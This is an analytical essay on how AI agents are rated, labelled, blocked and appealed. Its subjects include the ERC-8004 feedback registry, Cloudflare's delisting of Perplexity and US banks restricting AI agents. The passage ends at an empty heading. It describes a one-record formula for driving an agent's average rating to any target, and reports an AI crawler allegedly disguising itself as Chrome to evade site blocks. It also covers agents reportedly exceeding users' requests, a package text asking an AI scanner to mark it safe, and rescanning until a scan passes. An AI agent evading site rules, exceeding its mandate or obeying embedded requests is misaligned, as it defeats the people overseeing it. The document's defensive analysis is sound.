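A feedback record contains the agent's number, the reviewer's blockchain address, a value, the value's number of decimal places, and two free-text tags for what the value measures, such as "uptime". A value of 9990 with two decimal places means 99.90. The record can link to a file with evidence, such as proof of payment. The reviewer can withdraw the record, and anyone can reply to it.

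The ERC-8004 registry accepts feedback on an agent from any address except those of the agent's owner and operators. The rater may be a person, a script or another AI agent, so ERC-8004 is only partly a system in which AIs rate AIs. The record doesn't show which kind of rater gave each rating, so nobody can tell from it how many came from AIs.

A function called getSummary calculates an agent's average:

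score = sum of the selected values ÷ number of selected records

The person or program asking for the score selects the reviewers and can restrict the tags. Withdrawn records don't count.

### What 155,300 records contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every feedback record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May, 155,300 in all. The values use incompatible scales. Some reviewers rate from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, some enter 1 for yes and 0 for no, and 730 records on Base contain an agent's revenue. An agent with a quality rating of 95 and a revenue record of 1,600 would have a meaningless average of 847.5.

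Selecting a single tag doesn't prevent this, because reviewers also use the same tag differently. The 19 Ethereum records tagged "review" have a median value of 4, but a quarter of them have values of 86 or higher. Some reviewers apparently gave stars and others gave percentages.

The records also contain little evidence that the reviewer used the agent. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of records had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there normally accept. Some of the others may have used free services, but a reader of the registry can't distinguish them from reviewers who used nothing.

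*Sybil reviewers* are multiple identities that one party runs as if they were independent. To find them, Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent money to each reviewer's address and flagged groups of reviewers whose money led back to the same account.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
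| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of a record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged reviewers wrote nearly all the feedback. If one party runs all the addresses in a group, their errors are perfectly correlated, so the group is effectively one rater regardless of its size.

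A shared source of money does not prove fraud, because a cryptocurrency exchange may be the first to fund the addresses of many unrelated customers. The behaviour of the largest groups is stronger evidence, since their members worked through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and tags. This looks automated, but an honest company that scanned every agent from several addresses might produce a similar pattern.

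Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged feedback raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and hardly changed it on Base. The percentages in the table are therefore better evidence that the ratings aren't independent than that most of them are dishonest. Even if the ratings are honest, counting reviewers would overstate the number of independent opinions.

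### From 99.9 to zero with one record

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. Its ratings add up to 1,552 × 99.9 = 155,044.8. The registry accepts any value between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸, so an attacker can submit a single rating of −155,044.8, and the new average is

(155,044.8 − 155,044.8) ÷ 1,553 = 0

One record with the value (n + 1)t − nm moves an average from *m* to a target *t*, where *n* is the number of existing ratings. An attacker can use the same formula to raise a bad agent's average to 100. Lowering or raising an average this way costs one transaction fee, about a quarter of a cent on Base.

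Agents on Base had received a median of $0.70 in payments that the researchers could attribute to them, which made few of them worth attacking. But the fee doesn't rise with an agent's income, so ruining an agent that handled thousands of dollars would cost just as little.

ERC-8004's specification warns that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to Sybil reviewers, and it never presents them as a trust signal. Its getSummary function won't run without a list of chosen reviewers, and the specification leaves the serious scoring to outside services. The attack above cannot affect a relying party that selects five reviewers it trusts, because the attacker's record never enters the calculation.

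This is a fair defence of the standard, but a relying party that came to the registry to find out whether to trust a stranger now has to decide which strangers to trust as reviewers. Xiong and colleagues point out that the services that were supposed to rate the reviewers don't exist yet. A relying party that names its own reviewers has in effect appointed a panel, so it has to worry about shared errors again.

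### Bounded scales and medians

Xiong and colleagues propose that each tag should have a fixed unit and range, which the registry would enforce. They also recommend combining ratings with a median, or an average that leaves out the extremes. The table shows how many false ratings an attacker would need under each rule. The popular agent is the one with 1,552 ratings, and the small agent is invented and has four ratings of 80.

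| Rule | To pull the popular agent below 90 | To lift the small agent to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, any value allowed | 1 | 1 |
| Average, values from 0 to 100 | 171 | 4 |
| Median, values from 0 to 100 | about 1,550 | 4 |

On Base, 171 ratings would cost 46 cents and 1,550 would cost about $4. Limiting ratings to a fixed range is still worthwhile because it prevents accidents such as entering revenue as a quality score. Using the median makes a real difference only for agents with many honest ratings, and the average rated agent on Base has 4.3 ratings. Allowing each reviewer only one rating per agent would prevent cases like the reviewer who sent 1,181 records about the same agent, but an attacker can get around that limit by opening more addresses.

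Medians can also hide serious harm to a few customers. If an agent steals from five of its 100 customers, those five might rate it 0 while the other 95 rate it 100. Its median rating would still be 100, though its average would fall to 95. Serious accusations should therefore bypass the score and go to someone who can investigate them, even if most turn out to be false.

### Proof of a real transaction

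A registry could accept feedback only from reviewers who had paid the agent. This would help most against false bad reviews, because an attacker would have to buy from the competitor it wanted to damage. It would do much less against false good reviews, because an agent's owner can pay the agent from a new address, write a good review and get the money back. Giving larger payments more weight, which Xiong and colleagues suggest as one option, has the same weakness, since the owner can reuse the same $1,000 for each review.

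The rule would also exclude people with useful things to report. A security researcher who examines an agent's code, or a bystander whose data it leaks, may never buy anything from the agent. Xiong and colleagues' milder version would accept all feedback but count records with and without evidence separately. The researcher's report would stay available, and a relying party could decide whether reviewers who haven't paid matter.

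Another proposal is to group reviewers by the source of their money and cap each group's influence. This would have given most of the feedback on BNB Smart Chain and Base the weight of only a few reviewers. Attackers would respond by funding each address separately, so the cap would raise their costs without stopping them. It would also sometimes limit the influence of unrelated reviewers who use the same exchange.

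### Limiting what a false rating can cost

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) assumes that some ratings will be false and limits the money at risk. Agents in the system extend each other fixed amounts of trust. A buyer can pay an unknown seller only through a chain of agents that trust one another, and every link must have enough unused trust to cover the payment. The payment reserves that trust. Positive or neutral feedback from the buyer releases it, and negative feedback uses it up permanently.

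Suppose honest agents have extended only two links of $10 each to members of a criminal group. The criminals can create thousands of agents that praise and trust one another, but every payment from an honest buyer to any of them must pass through one of the two links, so honest buyers can't have more than $20 at risk. In simulated attacks with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within a limit of this kind. Authorising an ordinary payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21.

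A hostile buyer could try to exhaust honest agents' trust by leaving false negative feedback. In AgentValve, the buyer first has to pay honest sellers and give them positive feedback, and it can then do damage worth at most a fixed multiple of what it paid. The multiple is three if chains can have up to four links.

The guarantee depends on a set of starting agents that everyone assumes are honest. A new seller has to pay one of them for its first link, which gives these agents considerable power over who can enter the market. The limit also covers only the price of the service. A $2 skill that steals a bank password can cost its user far more, so AgentValve suits simple purchases much better than software that gets access to a computer.

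### Separate credentials instead of one score

A registry could also drop the overall score and give each agent a set of *credentials*, signed statements that each cover one fact. One might state that a named company verified the operator's identity, another that version 2.1 passed a particular security test in May, and a third that the agent completed 400 paid deliveries. ERC-8004 already has some of the parts for this in its tags and planned validation registry.

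The reasoning for credentials is good, but it isn't backed by measurements like those of ERC-8004. With credentials, nobody has to average revenue with star ratings. Fake customers can't produce a security certificate, however many there are. If the agent's developer releases a new version, the test result expires but the identity check remains valid. A bank could require the identity check and a recent test, and ignore customer ratings.

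Anyone who relies on credentials has to trust the organisations that issue them. They need a list of acceptable issuers, which favours established ones. Many users will still want a single number, so someone will probably combine the credentials into a score. Issuers that use AI raters can also make the same errors. Each credential should therefore name the model used, so that a bank asking for two security tests doesn't get both from the same model.

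## How a wrong label spreads once others block on it

A relying party has to decide how likely harm must be before it blocks. Suppose that, given a label and any other evidence, an agent has a probability *p* of being harmful. Blocking it costs W if it is harmless, and admitting it costs M if it is harmful. The expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*) × W and the expected cost of admitting is *p* × M, so blocking is cheaper when

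*p* > W ÷ (W + M)

If missing a harmful agent does twenty times as much harm as wrongly blocking a harmless one, the threshold for blocking is a 1 in 21 chance, or about 4.8%, that the agent is harmful. A company that follows this rule will reasonably block an agent that is 95% likely to be harmless. Most of the systems on its blocklist may therefore be harmless even when the rule works as intended.

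This becomes a problem when somebody else reads the blocklist as a list of harmful systems. A bank might block any agent with more than a 4.8% chance of being harmful, because fraud is expensive. For a recipe website, a miss might be only twice as bad as a wrong block, which gives a threshold of 33%. If the website copies the bank's blocklist, it also adopts the bank's threshold and will turn away agents with a 5% chance of being harmful. The website could make its own decisions if the bank shared its probabilities and evidence.

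The threshold also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a marketplace loses $20,000 when it admits a harmful skill, and a wrong block costs the developer $950 in sales and the marketplace $50 in fees. The threshold is 4.8% if the marketplace counts the developer's loss as well as its own, but 0.25% if it counts only its own.

### One shared source or twenty independent ones

Suppose twenty services each block 2% of harmless agents. If each has its own rater and the raters err independently, the chance that at least one service blocks a given harmless agent is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If all twenty use the same rater, the chance is only 2%, but an agent blocked by one service is blocked by all twenty. The table shows the results for 1,000 harmless agents.

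| | Twenty independent raters | One shared rater |
|---|---|---|
| Not blocked anywhere | 668 agents | 980 agents |
| Blocked by one service | 272 | 0 |
| Blocked by two | 53 | 0 |
| Blocked by three to nineteen | 7 | 0 |
| Blocked by all twenty | practically none | 20 |
| Total wrong blocks | 400 | 400 |

The number of wrong blocks is the same, but the harm depends on how they are spread among developers. A developer whose agent is blocked by one service loses about a twentieth of the market and can point to nineteen services that accept the agent, while a developer blocked by all twenty has no customers left and no favorable label to show anyone.

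The shared rater still has advantages. Its mistakes affect 20 developers instead of 332, and correcting one label can restore access everywhere. It also lowers the chance that a harmful agent gets into at least one service. If each rater catches 85% of harmful agents, that chance is 96% with twenty independent raters and 15% with a shared one. However, an agent that gets past the shared rater can enter all twenty services.

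When twenty services follow the same label, its source should require stronger evidence than a single service would if losing all twenty hurts a developer more than twenty times as much as losing one. Suppose it hurts 100 times as much, and a miss does each service twenty times as much harm as a single wrong block does. The source should then apply the label only if the probability that it is correct is above 100 ÷ (100 + 400), or 20%, compared with 4.8% for a service deciding alone.

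### From one label to many blocks

Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, is a shared source of labels for the more than 20% of web domains that use it. It keeps a list of *Verified bots*, automated visitors that identify themselves honestly and don't abuse their access. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that since July 2026 a Verified bot gets in only if the website allows bots with its purpose, while Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. They call the loss of trusted status across these domains "a deterrent with teeth", and it would do just as much damage to an honest operator that Cloudflare had misjudged.

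According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, a service is removed from the global list if its traffic doesn't match its declared purpose, if an attacker breaks into its internet addresses, or if it has an unpatched vulnerability. The last two don't require bad intentions on the operator's part. It makes sense to stop trusting a service while an attacker controls its addresses, but the operator is also a victim and needs a quick way back onto the list once it has fixed the problem.

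Raters can also copy one another, as antivirus companies found. In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky described an experiment in which it took 20 harmless files, deliberately labelled ten of them as malware, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, where other companies could see its verdicts. Within ten days, as many as 14 other companies were flagging the falsely labelled files. Kaspersky acknowledged that oversensitive detection rules might explain some of these flags, so the experiment doesn't show how many companies copied. An AI rater might copy without anyone planning it, for example if it finds another rater's verdict while searching the web for information about an agent.

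Copied flags make weak evidence look strong. When 1% of skills are harmful, a flag from the example rater in earlier sections is right about 15% of the time. If three equally accurate, independent raters flag the same skill, the probability that it is harmful rises to 98%. If two of the three flags are copies of the first, the probability stays at 15%. A marketplace that can't tell copies from independent findings may therefore be very confident in a block that rests on one rater's evidence.

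A label can also spread from a part to the whole, as when one flagged skill counts against its repository. With agents, this can happen through what Cloudflare calls an *intermediary*, a service that many people use to run agents. If a website blocks the intermediary because one customer's agent misbehaved, it blocks every other customer too. Cloudflare is experimenting with a note in each request that names the party behind it, so that a website can block one customer and admit the rest. Lee and Becker concede that this may not work for people who need to stay anonymous.

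Sometimes the spread is deliberate. Lee and Becker announced that, from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare would apply the stricter of a website's rules to any crawler that collects pages for both web search and AI training. A website that blocked training would also block Googlebot, unless its owner opted out. Cloudflare aims to make companies run separate crawlers for separate purposes. Until they do, a website could disappear from search results because of a correct label about training.

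A block can prevent a system from producing the evidence that would clear it. A shopping agent that no shop admits can't build up a record of honest purchases. The shops never find out what the agent would have done, so their records show how many agents they blocked but not how many of those blocks were mistakes.

A blocked crawler can still give some evidence of good behaviour by leaving when told to. But the block also gives the crawler's operator a reason to hide its identity, and the next rater may reasonably treat the disguise as a sign of bad intentions. A wrong label can therefore lead to behaviour that seems to confirm it.

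### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity, an AI service that answers questions using web pages, from its list of Verified bots. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, explain that the case began with complaints from Cloudflare's customers. These customers had excluded Perplexity in *robots.txt*, a file that states which pages of a website bots may visit, and had set up rules to block both of its declared crawlers. They said that Perplexity could still get their content.

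Cloudflare confirmed that the blocks worked against the declared crawlers. It then set up several new websites that no search engine had indexed and prohibited all bots from visiting them. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about these websites, Perplexity described their content in detail.

Corral and colleagues report that when a website blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived labelled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. They came from addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched between addresses and networks. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million of them a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler. Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, whose crawler read robots.txt and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the prohibition from robots.txt and showed ChatGPT's crawler a block page instead, the crawler stopped again.

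Perplexity replied on X that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a company that runs web browsers in the cloud for other firms. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes the post, in which Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. If that is right, at least 98.5% of the disguised requests came from somebody else. Perplexity also accused Cloudflare of wanting publicity, and argued that its assistant fetches pages when a user asks a question, whereas a traditional crawler collects millions of pages in advance.

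The BrowserBase explanation could account for most of the disguised traffic without undermining the experiment. The test websites were new and unlisted, so Perplexity must have obtained their content with its own software or through a supplier. Its argument about users' questions is a reason not to apply rules for crawlers to an assistant, but it doesn't explain why a blocked request would come back disguised as Chrome.

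It remains unresolved who sent the 3 to 6 million daily requests, and whether a website's rules for crawlers should also apply to an assistant acting for a user. Identifying the sender would require matching the requests in Cloudflare's records with those of Perplexity and BrowserBase. Neither Cloudflare's post nor the reply that TechRadar quotes describes such a comparison. Cloudflare and Perplexity both had money at stake, since Cloudflare sells tools for controlling bots and Perplexity needs access to websites.

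The labelling was only partly automated. Customers' complaints started the investigation, and Corral and colleagues describe targeted tests and a decision by the company, not an automatic delisting. Cloudflare used machine learning and network signals to build a fingerprint to recognise the disguised crawler. Its bot-management system also scored the crawler's requests as automated, so websites that already blocked bots rejected them without a new decision. Cloudflare then added the fingerprint to a blocking rule available to all its customers, including non-paying ones.

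A fingerprint can show that requests resemble one another, but not who ordered them. If Perplexity is right, Cloudflare wrongly attached Perplexity's name to the fingerprint. Other BrowserBase customers could then have lost access to websites because of what Perplexity had allegedly done.

Cloudflare still stands by the delisting. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, quotes an October 2026 company post that cites it as a precedent. But Cloudflare's documentation still gives "Perplexity-User" as an example in its older list of Verified bot categories. The page is probably just outdated, but it shows that two versions of a label can remain in circulation even within one company.

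### Banks and AI agents in late 2026

In October 2026, several large American banks restricted AI agents that log in to customers' accounts with the customers' own passwords. The table combines information from National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

| Bank | Position on outside AI agents |
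|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Doesn't let them act in accounts; allows read-only data through approved services |
| Citigroup | Doesn't let them log in or make transactions; allows limited read-only access |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents; is building connections that can't move money |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks them from its platforms |
| Bank of America | Limits their access to consumer deposits |
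| Wells Fargo | No outright block; from 24 November, customers use agents at their own risk |

These are mostly rules about a whole class of systems, so an agent with a perfect record is treated the same as a reckless one. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, some agents had reportedly tried to do more than their users asked, but there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank hadn't seen any rogue agents on its systems. The banks are acting mainly on how much harm an agent could do if they failed to block it, which the threshold formula allows even when the probability of harm is low.

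Some banks may also gain from blocking harmless agents. National Law Review lists the loss of deposits among banks' concerns, alongside security, fraud and unclear regulation. An agent could automatically move a customer's money from a checking account paying about 0.1% interest to an alternative paying 3.3% to 5%. One estimate put the potential cost to banks at $47 billion a year. If a wrong block saves a bank money, W is negative for the bank, and under the formula it should block the agent however safe the agent is. The customer still loses the higher interest, so a threshold that counted everyone's losses would be higher.

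An agent labelled "unauthorised" may have the customer's approval but not the bank's. A banking source told Reuters, according to Gulf News, that an agent's activity isn't automatically unauthorised if the customer willingly shared the password. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks unauthorised agents' attempts to move money 10 to 20 times a week, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocked transfers the customers wanted.

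The banks also have trouble telling whether a customer or an agent is logging in. An agent with a customer's password has the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record. A bank that detects agents by their behaviour could mistake an unusually quick customer for an agent and lock that person out of their own account.

### What vendors promise

Several companies sell labels meant to help with this problem. Arkose Labs says it classifies every agent session as "self-disclosing good, non-disclosing good, or malicious" (Help Net Security, *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions*). A business can then allow, monitor or block each class separately at sign-up, login, checkout and other steps. Arkose also says personal agents identify themselves less than 3% of the time, which would make rules based on self-identification nearly useless.

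These are a vendor's claims, and the announcement gives no error rates. The three labels combine two questions, whether an agent says what it is and whether it means harm, and none of them fits an agent that Arkose can't assess. Arkose is introducing an identifier that stays with an agent when it changes networks or releases a new version. This would help a bank recognise a repeat offender, but a wrong label attached to the identifier would also stay with the agent, even after an update had fixed the original problem.

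Socure, an identity-verification company, rates AI agents on who is behind them, what they have permission to do and how risky their history is. Biometric Update's *Socure launches Agent Intelligence to verify who's behind AI agents* reports that clients receive the three results separately and can allow, limit or deny an action, or ask for more proof. Socure claims near-perfect accuracy in identifying named consumer agents, but this comes from its own laboratory tests. Recognising Meta's assistant Muse is also much easier than knowing whether Muse is doing what its user wants.

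Cloudflare labels some requests "definitely automated" based on known fingerprints and others "likely automated" based on a machine-learning score. Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes a planned model that will keep adjusting itself to new traffic, without formal versions. This could help it keep up with attackers who change tactics within minutes, but a developer who disputes last week's label may find that the model has changed since then.

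Lee and Elmore also describe responses meant to stop bot developers from working out how Cloudflare's defences operate. A website could randomly block, challenge or admit a suspected bot, or feed it pages with fake prices. Fake prices would waste a malicious scraper's time, but if Cloudflare had mislabelled a harmless shopping agent, they might lead its user to turn down a good offer. Neither the user nor the agent's developer would know that a label was responsible. Arkose's system at least tells a blocked agent that the service doesn't support agents at that step and points it to one that does.

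### Graded restrictions

A relying party can often limit an agent without blocking it. Suppose read-only access costs a harmless agent's user a fifth as much as a full block and prevents four-fifths of the harm from a bad agent. With the cost of a wrong block as the unit and a miss costing 20, the expected costs are:

- full access: 20*p*
- read-only access: 0.2(1 − *p*) + 4*p*
- full block: 1 − *p*

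Full access has the lowest expected loss when the probability of harm is below 1.2%, read-only access between 1.2% and 16.7%, and a full block above that. Without the read-only option, the relying party would have blocked every agent above 4.8%. With it, agents between 1.2% and 4.8% get read-only instead of full access, but they can keep working and building a record.

Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced a system that checks whether each Verified bot obeys robots.txt and slows down when a website replies "Too Many Requests". According to Rijo, Cloudflare plans to turn the results into a published rating called a *trust band*, and eventually to let customers choose how low a bot's rating can fall before they treat it differently. Cloudflare hasn't set a date.

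A trust band would be fairer than a single delisting because it would show which behaviour lowered a bot's standing, and that standing could rise again. As described, though, the band covers only bots already Verified, so a bot that Cloudflare has delisted would still need another way to show that it has changed.

Graded restrictions work less well when one action can do all the damage. A skill can read a saved password in a moment, so limiting it to ten minutes a day wouldn't help much.

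### Expiry dates and recorded provenance

An expiry date on a label forces the rater to review it. If a rater reviews its blocks every month and each review catches half of the remaining wrong ones, a wrong block lasts two months on average instead of indefinitely. Expiry shouldn't automatically restore full access, because an attacker could wait for the date and return. It is safer to reassess the system before the label expires and, if nobody does so in time, change its status to "untested" with limited access.

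A review of a label needs new evidence, because a model that rereads the same files will often repeat its mistake. Two services that copy from each other could renew a wrong label forever, each citing the other's current listing. A copied label should expire on the same day as the original, and only a new examination should extend it.

Each label needs provenance, a record of where it came from. The record should list the original rater, the date, the exact version of the rated system, the evidence, and any other labels the rater saw. A marketplace that receives three flags could then see that two are copies of the third and count all three as one. The record also makes it possible to find the copies when the original rater corrects its label.

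Arkose says it will let clients export a history of how it classified each session and when its detection signals changed. That would cover part of the record, but clients couldn't see whether another company's label influenced a classification. Vendors may be reluctant to reveal this because their sources are part of what they sell. They could still give each original finding an identifier, so that clients could count independent findings without learning how each one was made.

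### Human confirmation before a block

Human review is practical for labels, though not for millions of individual visits a day. One person can examine the case against a crawler before a block reaches thousands of websites. Schwab's 10 to 20 blocked attempts a week are also few enough for someone to check each one, perhaps by asking the customer.

Reviewing a wrong label can prevent more wrong blocks when companies share a rater. In the example of 1,000 harmless agents, a shared rater produces 20 wrong labels that lead to 400 wrong blocks. With twenty independent raters, people would have to review 400 wrong labels to prevent the same number of blocks. Companies that save money by sharing a rater could spend some of the savings on a reviewer.

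The reviewer, like the members of a panel, should reach a verdict before seeing the AI's. People will still make mistakes, and an attack may be too fast to wait for a review. In an emergency, the rater could impose a block for a few hours while a person examines the case. The services that follow the rater's label should receive the block with the same time limit, so that they don't keep blocking after the original block ends.

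## How a label can be contested and corrected

Some wrong labels will pass every check made before a block, so the affected party needs a way to get them corrected. The case of two skills from ClawSec, a collection of security tools for OpenClaw, shows how hard this can be. ClawHub marked one, clawsec-clawhub-checker, as suspicious and blocked the other, clawsec-scanner, as malware.

A user overrode the warning on the suspicious skill, installed it and read its code. The skill started other programs and copied and rewrote files, but it had no disguised code, built-in passwords or direct network connections. The user thought it looked legitimate and that its handling of programs and files had probably triggered the scan. The override didn't work on the blocked skill, so the user couldn't check it in the same way. The user asked publicly whether the block was a false positive or the skill was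 compromised. The outcome is unknown, and so is whether clawsec-scanner was harmless.

When a scanner flags a security tool, the tool may be harmless or someone may have tampered with it. Security tools often look like malware because they contain examples of it. A ramimac.me review of flagged skills includes a skill auditor with 120 findings, whose test files contain eight malicious samples. The review calls this result a "benign true positive", meaning the scanner correctly found threat patterns in a harmless tool. But a security tool is also a good target for tampering, because users tend to give it wide access to their computers.

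### What the developer needs to know

A working appeal process has eight parts: notice of the label, the reasons and evidence for it, the exact version of the system that was rated, a way to submit counter-evidence, a reviewer other than the original rater, a deadline, a rule for what happens while the appeal is pending, and a correction sent to everyone who relied on the label.

A developer who isn't notified of a block may learn of it only when users complain. ClawHub e-mails developers when a scan finds a version malicious, and they can then download the stored results for that version, according to OpenClaw. Each finding usually includes the relevant part of the skill and the reason it was flagged. OpenClaw hides low-confidence findings from the public summary, which is fair to developers as long as they can still see any finding that influenced the verdict. Developers need to see the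 relevant code as well as the reason, because the reason a rater gives may not be what caused the label.

A developer who isn't shown the evidence for an accusation can only deny it. In *Appeal for Account Suspension*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity wrote that they had lost their account for using OpenClaw, but that they had never used it. Nobody has verified the claim, and the user can hardly prove that they never ran a program. A log entry with a date and time would at least give them something specific to dispute.

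The evidence also has to match the version the rater saw. A reviewer who examines a newer version by mistake could clear a dangerous old one, or blame the developer for a fault that is already gone. ClawHub's record for a skill named Clawshi shows the version number, verdict, confidence, time and model. OpenClaw is stricter when it investigates scans that time out. Before rerunning ClawScan on a skill, a program checks the path, type, size and hash of every original file, and stops if any have changed. Reviewers of appeals could use the same check.

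### A way to answer

OpenClaw's *CLI*, a guide to ClawHub's command-line tool, describes a note that developers can attach to explain unusual behaviour to the scanner in advance. For example, a developer could explain that a skill uses the network only to reach a weather service. In May, according to ClawHub, owners could also request a rescan and might be able to appeal by explaining what had changed or why the flag was wrong.

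By late November, OpenClaw was telling developers whose skill version had been blocked to read the scan results, fix the skill and upload it under a new version number. This works when the skill has a fault, but a developer whose skill was wrongly labeled can only alter harmless code until it passes the scan. The developer of Clawsy, a Mac app that works with OpenClaw, removed all the executable code from the app's skill, leaving two documentation files, and then asked ClawHub to clear the "suspicious" flag. A clean scan of the new version wouldn't show whether the old label was wrong.

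OpenClaw says ClawHub can lift a hold after confirming a false positive, but doesn't explain how a developer gets that confirmation. The appeal form is for people who have lost access to their accounts.

Developers without a proper channel for appeals will improvise. One publisher put a request inside the package, asking for its status to change from "Suspicious" to "Safe". ClawHub advised readers to treat the publisher's claims as context and rely on the source code. This was right, because a rater that followed such requests would also follow an attacker's. Developers should submit counter-evidence separately from the files under review, in a form the reviewer can check. For example, a log that the reviewer can reproduce by running the skill is much better evidence than a developer's assurance.

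### Deadlines and interim treatment

OpenClaw promised a security reporting process with defined response times when it launched scanning in February. Its November moderation guide gives no deadline or typical time for reviewing a blocked skill, and no figure for how often ClawHub reverses a label.

Copyright holders get a more formal process. According to OpenClaw's *Content Rights Requests*, they can complain without signing in and receive a case number, and staff review each request manually. The case number gives both sides a record of when the wait began, though it doesn't guarantee a quick decision. Developers with a blocked skill should get a process at least as formal.

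A deadline also needs a consequence, or the marketplace will have little reason to meet it. But if a late decision automatically restored the skill, attackers could flood the queue with appeals and wait. A reasonable compromise is to send late cases to a more senior reviewer and publish how many there are.

Whether a skill stays blocked during an appeal should depend on the evidence against it. A skill that has sent passwords to an unknown server should stay blocked, while one with a misleading description could return with a warning. If only the latest version is in dispute, the marketplace can keep offering the last version that passed. Without a rule for this period, a small developer could lose all their users before winning the appeal, or a password stealer could stay available for weeks because its publisher had appealed.

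### How existing routes compare

The table compares four routes as their operators or outside researchers describe them. A dash means that the descriptions mention nothing of the kind.

| | ClawHub | ERC-8004 | Arkose | Scientific Agent Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | E-mail about malicious versions | Public record | Message to the blocked agent | Published scan report |
| Evidence | Downloadable scan results | Optional linked file | Message says the step doesn't support agents | Published findings |
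| Version rated | Named | Agent's number only | Session and agent ID | Library release |
| Counter-evidence | Note to the scanner | Public reply | – | Route for contesting findings |
| Independent reviewer | Staff can lift holds | – | – | Maintainers check findings |
| Deadline | – | – | – | – |
| In the meantime | Skill may be hidden or blocked | Rating still counts | Agent can use a supported path | Skill stays available |
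| Correction | Current verdict available online | Withdrawn rating stays visible with a flag | Client can export past classifications | List of recurring false positives |

ERC-8004 has no one to rule on disputed ratings. Xiong and colleagues explain that reviewers can withdraw only their own feedback, so the owner of a wrongly rated agent has to rely on the reviewer to withdraw the rating. Anyone can reply to a rating, but a reply doesn't change the average. If an attacker used a single extreme rating to bring an agent's average down to zero, it would stay at zero wherever that rating was counted, even if the owner posted a convincing rebuttal.

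Arkose's records could help settle a dispute, but they go to the business that blocked the agent, not to the agent's developer. According to Help Net Security, the records also show what a new detection signal would have caught in past sessions. A business could also use them to look for harmless sessions that an old signal had blocked.

Scientific Agent Skills is a library of 163 skills for researchers. K-Dense (2026), the company that maintains the library, announced in April that it had started scanning the skills with Cisco's scanner and publishing the results. Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Scientific Agent Skills* that the August scan produced 988 findings, 34 of them critical. Three rules produced 28 of the critical findings. These rules flag skills that both read a setting from the user's computer and contact the network. Many harmless skills do both because they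 need a key to use an online service, and K-Dense lists this pattern as a recurring false positive.

K-Dense's reviewers checked the 33 critical findings from a July scan and rejected all of them. They hadn't yet checked the 34 critical findings in the August report when it came out, so readers had good reason to doubt most of these findings but no ruling on any of them. The same rules had kept producing critical findings after the July ones were rejected, so the rule behind a wrong label needs to be corrected along with the label.

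### When the same model reviews the appeal

In May, GPT-5.5 produced nearly all the verdicts in *ClawHub Security Signals*. If the same model rescans a skill, it will probably repeat any mistake that came from misunderstanding the skill. ClawScan also considers a skill's moderation history, so one wrong label could become evidence for another.

If the verdict varies at random, rescans help whoever asks most often. Suppose each scan has an 85% chance of catching a particular malicious skill, and the scans are independent. An attacker who needs only one clean result from ten rescans would succeed with probability

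1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%

Scans of the same files are usually less independent than this, so the real chance would be lower. A marketplace should still limit rescans of unchanged files and consider all the results, not just the latest one.

A different model may catch some mistakes, but models often share errors, so the reviewer also needs new evidence or human judgement. ClawHub's staff have the tools to act on such a review. A description of these tools hosted by Tessl lists commands to rescan a skill, lift a hold, unban a user and "remediate" automatic bans. The last command suggests that ClawHub expected some automatic bans to need correcting, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

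### Reasons that help attackers

Explaining the reasons for a label, like publishing the criteria, can help attackers avoid detection. OpenClaw accepts much of this risk by publishing ClawScan, a tool with the scanner and judge settings it says ClawHub uses in production. Developers can test a skill before they upload it, and researchers can reproduce ClawHub's results and suggest improvements. Attackers can also test versions in private until one passes, then upload only that one.

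I think publishing the tool is defensible, but ClawHub then has to assume that a skill written by a careful attacker will pass ClawScan. It needs other checks that the attacker can't test against in advance, such as running some skills in a sandbox under varying conditions.

A rater that keeps its settings secret can still describe the harmful behaviour without revealing how it was detected. An honest developer can respond to a specific claim such as "this skill sends saved passwords to an outside server". An attacker already knows what the skill does, so the claim gives away little about how to hide it. But an attacker who reads "this skill contains an encoded string of more than 200 characters" learns to use shorter strings.

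This compromise fails when the detection rule itself is wrong, as with K-Dense's recurring false positives. The developer then can't identify the error from a description of the behaviour, so someone who can see the rule has to review it for them. This reviewer's independence matters more when the rater reveals less.

### Appeals written by AI

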